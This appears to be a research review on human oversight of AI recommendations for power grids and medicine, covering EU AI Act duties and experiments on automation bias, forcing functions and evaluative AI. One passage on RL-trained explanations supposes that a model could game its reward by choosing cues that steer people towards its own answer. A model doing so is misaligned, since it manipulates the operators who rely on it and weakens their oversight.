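The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest technical duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use. The Act's list of such uses includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product that an independent body has to assess under EU safety law, as is the case for many medical devices. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for both groups:

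| System that recommends | Likely status | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| actions on a power grid | high-risk if it has a safety function | 2 December 2027 |
| drug doses | high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| settings in a chemical plant | not on the list of uses, but high-risk if it is part of a product that needs independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |
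| routes to air traffic controllers | not on the list of uses; separate aviation rules apply | no date in the Act |

It isn't always obvious whether a program that advises grid operators has a safety function. A program that recommends how to prevent overloads probably does, since bad advice could contribute to a blackout, but one that only picks the cheapest of several plans that engineers have already found safe may not.

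Article 13 requires the developer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation that uses it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and the human oversight it needs. Where applicable, the instructions must describe what the system can provide to help explain its output.

Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. The developer has to design it so that they can:

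- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that give recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or override its output, in any particular situation
- stop it safely

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

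Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires an explanation of each recommendation. A grid tool could probably comply by showing the predicted load on every line and including good instructions, even if nobody could say why the program preferred one action to another. The sentences that a language model wrote in *XRL-LLM* wouldn't be enough by themselves, because they could lead an operator to misinterpret the advice.

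Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to some people affected by a decision, such as a person refused a loan, but not to the operator who makes the decision. The right applies only to listed high-risk uses, and it excludes the part of the list that covers electricity and other infrastructure. It generally wouldn't cover the dosing system either, because that system is high-risk as a regulated product.

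The Act is stricter about malfunctions than most of the evaluations have been. Neither the GridOptions test nor the formaldehyde experiment included bad advice for people to notice. Of the experiments with professionals, the hospital simulation with deliberately unsafe doses comes closest to testing what Article 14 requires.

The duty on automation bias is also easier to meet on paper than in practice. A developer could mention the bias in the instructions and in training, but people who know about a bias can still have it. Some interface designs address the bias more directly by trying to make the operator check the advice.

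The power to override matters only if the operator has an alternative. An operator who rejects a recommendation must choose something else, and even doing nothing has consequences. If a line will overload in three minutes, a second option that she has already tested in the simulator is much more useful to her than a "reject" button.

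## Why do people defer when the reasons are on the screen, and what makes them check?

An operator who has a tested alternative can still accept bad advice without looking at it closely. In the tank game, most of the people who saw the reward bars never mentioned the false penalties in them, although they usually had minutes to look. Some researchers think people take any explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Others think people defer because checking takes too much effort, or because the explanation gives them nothing to check. Each view has some evidence, mostly from experiments with classifiers, simulated advice and language models.

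### Explanations as a sign of competence

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier experiments where explanations improved people's decisions, the system was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the system more often would therefore have raised their scores. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the system's help, while the system scored 87% alone.

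They therefore picked tasks that people and the system did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Some saw the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the most influential words in the review or gave a short argument for an answer to the logic question. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 in each group.

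On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the system scored 84%. People who saw the system's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. The explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The same thing happened with the logic questions.

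For the logic questions, the researchers wrote an argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at a similar length. A participant who read one of these arguments learned only that someone could argue for that answer. Similarly, an operator who reads a language model's justification of a recommendation learns little more than that someone could argue for it.

The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong, people with explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could recognise the system's mistakes on these reviews without help. They were also told after every answer whether they had been right, feedback that operators rarely get so quickly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned from these obvious mistakes to rely on the system less.

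*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites two other experiments that support this account. In one, explanations with no useful content increased people's trust. In the other, people who could see how a model had reached its prediction were less likely to notice large errors, apparently because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

### Weighing the effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people defer when checking isn't worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, if a system answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in a paragraph, reading the paragraph critically may be no easier than reading the passage.

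They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

The first experiment used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Without the highlighted route, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. The route made no difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest ones, where finding the way without help was hardest.

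The other experiments directly varied how hard the explanation was to check and how much money people earned for correct answers. Some people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to trace. Others saw a highlight that changed colour after it crossed a wall, which made the mistake obvious. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when people earned more.

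A rough formula shows how this choice might look to an operator. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* is the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation and *c* is the effort of checking, then a check is worth:

$$p\times d\times L-c$$

Suppose that 10% of recommendations are wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and each uncaught error causes a loss of 100 units. A check then prevents a loss of 5 units on average. If the operator considers the effort of checking as bad as losing 8 units, she will defer, but she will check if a better display reduces that to 3. If the designers then improve the system until only 2% of its recommendations are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of just 1 unit, so even the easier check is no longer worth the effort. Making a system more reliable can therefore make people less likely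 to catch the errors that remain.

People don't do this sum consciously, and they may misjudge every number in it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes reliance as depending on how accurate people think the system is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake. It adds that people have limited time and attention, and that an organisation can encourage overreliance by treating its AI system as authoritative. An operator might also consider who will get the blame. If her employer trusts the system, rejecting good advice could be worse for her than accepting bad advice.

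The maze experiments are good evidence that deference isn't inevitable. But every wrong suggestion in them came with an explanation that was visibly wrong, which is often not the case with real advice.

### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiment with Bansal, centre their theory on this feature (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that a clear account of the system's reasoning isn't enough. In their view, most explanations in earlier studies didn't let people verify the answer, and for most tasks no kind of explanation makes verification easy.

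A route through a maze passes their test because a person can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review fail because they show what the classifier reacted to but leave the reader to decide whether the reviewer liked the beer.

This account overlaps with the one based on effort, since making an answer easier to verify also reduces the effort of checking it. But they differ on what happens when people try harder. Higher pay might persuade someone to study a chart for longer, but if nothing in the chart bears on whether the advice is right, the extra effort won't reveal an error. Such a chart can also do harm if Bansal and colleagues are right that explanations make people more likely to agree.

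Fok and Weld also distinguish between *outcome-graded* reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and *strategy-graded* reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was sensible given what the person could know. The second standard suits reinforcement learning better, since sound advice can still turn out badly.

### When the parts of the advice agree

If explanations mainly persuade, splitting the advice into parts might only make it more persuasive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable. GPT-5.1, a language model, advised them after assessing each car three times, from its photographs, its specifications, and both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and some also saw the two separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both. The researchers chose the cars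 so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time.

| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts hidden | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts shown | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people significantly more likely to accept right advice (p = 0.007). People also rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but that drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). The separate verdicts had a similar effect on right advice but also made people significantly less likely to reject wrong advice (p = 0.040).

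The separate verdicts had this effect only when they agreed. Showing them then raised the acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. When they disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Yet agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had fixed the accuracy at 75% in both situations. People apparently treated two verdicts from the same model as independent evidence.

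Final decisions still became more accurate, rising from 62% correct among people with neither addition to 67% among people with both. But someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%. The additions brought people closer to that score by making them agree with the advice more often, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

The participants were ordinary car buyers who got no feedback, and the advice came from a language model, so the result may not hold for operators using a reinforcement-learning system. It still suggests a risk with reward bars, which split advice in a similar way. The same system learned the bars for overload, cost, wear and blackout risk from the same records, so a faulty meter could distort all four. If they all favour switching a substation, an operator may mistake them for four independent reasons to switch.

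### What an operator can verify

Fok and Weld write about AI advice in general. If we apply their argument to reinforcement learning, the answer depends on which part of the explanation the operator is trying to verify, though this is an inference rather than an experimental result.

If the display shows that the recommendation depends on the flow in one line, the operator can compare that reading with a second meter or phone someone at the substation. The importance scores help her choose which of several hundred readings to check first. However, a correct reading shows only that the system had the right input, and its recommendation could still be wrong.

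The operator can check the system's priorities by comparing the designers' weights with her own judgement of how much a blackout should count compared with wear on a switch, which no instrument can measure. She can also look through the list of reward types for anything missing, such as the safety of a maintenance crew. This lets her check the goal, but not whether the system has estimated the bars correctly.

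A Q-value is a prediction about the future, so nothing on the screen can confirm it. The operator can run a simulation or wait to see what happens. Waiting shows her only one outcome of one action, and by then it may be too late. A simulation is a much better check, as long as it doesn't rely on the same mistaken reading or forecast as the advice.

The checks therefore catch different faults. An operator who checks the readings can find a broken meter, and one who reads the list of reward types might notice the missing crew. But suppose the system has rarely seen a certain arrangement of lines and badly underestimates the risk of a blackout there. The readings are correct and the weights are reasonable, so the operator could check both carefully and still accept bad advice.

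A display could make consequences easier to check by imitating the highlighted route in the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare that route to the moves a chess program expects to follow its suggestion. A grid system could list its planned switching actions with the predicted load on each line after every step, so the operator could see whether any step broke a limit. People could check the maze route against the actual walls, but the predicted loads might come from the same system that made the mistaken recommendation, so an independent simulator would have to calculate them.

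### Deciding before seeing the advice

An easy check helps only if people do it. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step in a decision process that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people who made decisions about the food in photographs. In one design, people decided before they saw the advice and could then change their minds. In another, they had to wait for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked for it.

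People accepted wrong advice significantly less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also worked best for people who enjoy difficult thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition* and measure with a questionnaire. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing steps also reduced reliance on correct advice, so some of the improvement came from general caution.

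In Raees and Papangelis's review, forcing steps and second opinions were among the few measures that improved reliance. Explanations that listed important features or showed similar examples had no effect, and neither did displaying the system's uncertainty.

The review also suggests that experiments may underestimate overreliance in everyday use. To measure reliance, most of these studies asked participants to make a decision before seeing the recommendation, which is also a forcing step. An operator whose screen shows the recommendation straight away doesn't get that protection. The doctors in the simulated hospital ward also chose their own doses first. They stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, but the experiment can't show how many they would have stopped if the advice had come first.

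Deciding first is practical for a doctor, who usually has a treatment in mind. It would be harder for a grid operator who has thousands of ways to rearrange the lines and a few minutes to choose one. Asking her a smaller question first might be enough, such as which line worries her most. If the recommendation does nothing for that line, she has a specific reason to look more closely. Someone would need to test whether this has the same effect as deciding first.

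### Evidence for several options

The computer scientist Tim Miller thinks the recommendation itself is part of the problem. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he objects that most systems recommend one answer and then justify it. He proposes *evaluative AI*, which lets people explore several answers and shows the evidence for and against each, without necessarily recommending any.

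Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this idea that uses the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis *h* and an observation *e*, it is:

$$w(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid\text{not }h)}$$

The weight is positive if the observation is more likely when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less likely. Suppose an operator sees a high reading on a line, and either the line is overloaded or its meter is broken. A temperature sensor on the line shows heat, which happens in 60% of overloads but only 15% of meter faults. The ratio is 4, so the weight is about +1.4 in favour of an overload. The neighbouring lines show no change, which happens in 10% of overloads and 50% of meter faults. The ratio is 0.2, so the weight is about −1.6.

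If the two observations are otherwise unrelated, the weights add up to about −0.2. An operator who first thought both explanations equally likely should now put the chance of an overload at about 44%. The list is more useful to her than the total because she can check each item on it.

In Le and colleagues' experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this kind of evidence than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, and they relied on the system less. They also rejected correct advice slightly more often than people who got a recommendation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the method to photographs of skin conditions, showing the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

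These hypotheses are either true or false, unlike actions such as switching and redispatching. A reinforcement-learning version would therefore have to show something else, most obviously the full reward bars for each option. In the substation example, the screen could show both rows of penalties without giving totals or marking either option as best. But if the system's predictions were wrong, the evidence for both options would be wrong too.

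The screen would also have to leave out most of the options on a real grid, and choosing which ones to show is a kind of recommendation. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work better where people must make many decisions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study of evaluative AI, points out that weighing evidence takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It considers the effort worthwhile when the stakes are high and people have time to explore, which fits planning the next day's grid operations much better than responding to a sudden fault.

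Bansal and colleagues tried a compromise that saves some of this effort. Their system explained only its own answer when it was confident, and also highlighted the evidence for the alternative when it wasn't. Confidence was a sensible criterion, because the less confident half of the reviews contained seven of the system's eight mistakes. People agreed with the system less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Perhaps the second explanation made them doubt the system without helping them find the right answer. They also rated explanations of two answers as less useful.

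### Asking "why not?" and "what if?"

In a *contrastive* question, the operator asks why the system recommends one action instead of another. Reward bars compare two actions, so the operator can read the answer directly from them. The operator needs an alternative in mind to ask the question, so asking works a little like deciding first, but an operator who has no doubts won't ask.

An answer that leaves out the disadvantages of the recommended action could also have the persuasive effect that Bansal and colleagues observed.

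With a *what-if* question, the operator asks what the system would recommend if something in the situation were different. Suppose two meters on the same line disagree. She could ask for the recommendation with each reading. If it is the same both times, she doesn't need to find out which meter is right before she decides. If it changes, a phone call to the substation is worth the time. A question like this can make checking much less work, as long as the system recalculates the rest of the grid for each reading so that it doesn't evaluate an impossible state.

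These are reasons to expect such questions to help, but not evidence that operators would catch more errors. Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested contrastive explanations with a reinforcement-learning program, but they measured whether people could predict its next move.

### Putting the evidence within reach

People may check more often when the evidence is already on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people factual claims, each with a language model's verdict on whether it was true. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, then chose either to use the verdict or to say that the claim needed more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage.

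In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation did not significantly change either rate.

The explanations did reduce how much people read. Without a written explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some people seem to have used the explanation as a substitute for the evidence. This didn't measurably increase overreliance, and a few participants said that comparing the explanation with the documents helped them spot mistakes in the model's reasoning. But it could be a problem in a control room, where operators might read a clear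 summary instead of looking at the readings.

Everyone in this study had access to the documents, so it can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. The verdicts were also wrong half the time, so participants had much more reason to check than people using a system that is nearly always right. Participants faced no penalty for asking for more research, whereas an operator who delays may let a line overload.

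In an early trial of the study, people had unlimited time to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes per claim and asked people to judge whether the verdict was usable. When people have good enough evidence and enough time, they may simply do the task themselves, which checks the advice thoroughly but removes most of the benefit of having it.

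Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, went further and removed the verdict. People had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a short text. A language model told them what to look for, such as a certain pattern in the wording, but not what to conclude. At first this hardly helped. People were right in 51.3% of 21,263 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

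The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how people respond to an explanation. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write explanations, and its reward depended on *q*, the predicted probability that a person would decide correctly:

$$r=\max(1+\log q,\,-5)$$

This training method therefore heavily penalizes explanations that would probably mislead people, though the penalty never goes below −5. In a new experiment, people who saw explanations it produced were right 63.7% of the time, 8 to 12% better than people who saw explanations from other methods.

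This result is promising because the researchers trained the explanations to improve decisions instead of to please people. However, the model can also earn reward by choosing cues that steer people towards its own answer. People would then still be following its advice without knowing it, and they might repeat its errors. The training also needs cases with a known correct answer, which for a power grid would have to come from a simulator.

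### How far the tests cover reinforcement learning

None of the tests above used reinforcement-learning advice. Shu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the explanations, but the task was to classify a text. Bansal and colleagues used text classifiers, Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated their AI, and the studies of used cars and factual claims used language models.

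Some of the same designs appear in reinforcement-learning research. The doctors in the simulated ward decided first, and Fuxjäger and colleagues' grid assistant shows several options, but neither study measured how much its design helped people catch bad advice.

People can judge a reviewer's opinion or a car's price when they make the decision, but whether a reinforcement-learning recommendation is good depends on later events. A forcing step can make an operator think harder about the recommendation, but she may still have nothing to check it against unless the screen shows a simulation. The benefits found with classifiers might therefore be smaller with reinforcement learning, while the drawbacks would probably be just as great.

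### What checking costs

The simplest drawback is lost time. If an operator gets 100 recommendations in a shift and has to wait 30 seconds for each, she loses 50 minutes. Checking also takes attention she may need for something else, as the students in the simulated chemical plant found when the alarms came all at once. People who dislike a forcing step may also look for a way around it, such as entering any answer just to see the advice.

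A forcing step can also lead operators to reject good advice, which is a less noticeable problem. Suppose 90 of the 100 recommendations are right. Without the step, the operator rejects 4 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones. With it, she becomes more cautious and rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. She avoids two more errors but loses nine more good recommendations. The step is worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation does, on average, more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

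That may well be true of an action that could cause a blackout but is unlikely to be true of one that only saves a little money, so it would make sense to require a check only for the first kind. The system's own Q-values are a poor way to identify risky actions, because a system that underestimates a danger would also fail to trigger a check. Engineers could instead draw up a fixed list of risky actions, or require a check whenever an independent simulator's forecast differs from the system's.
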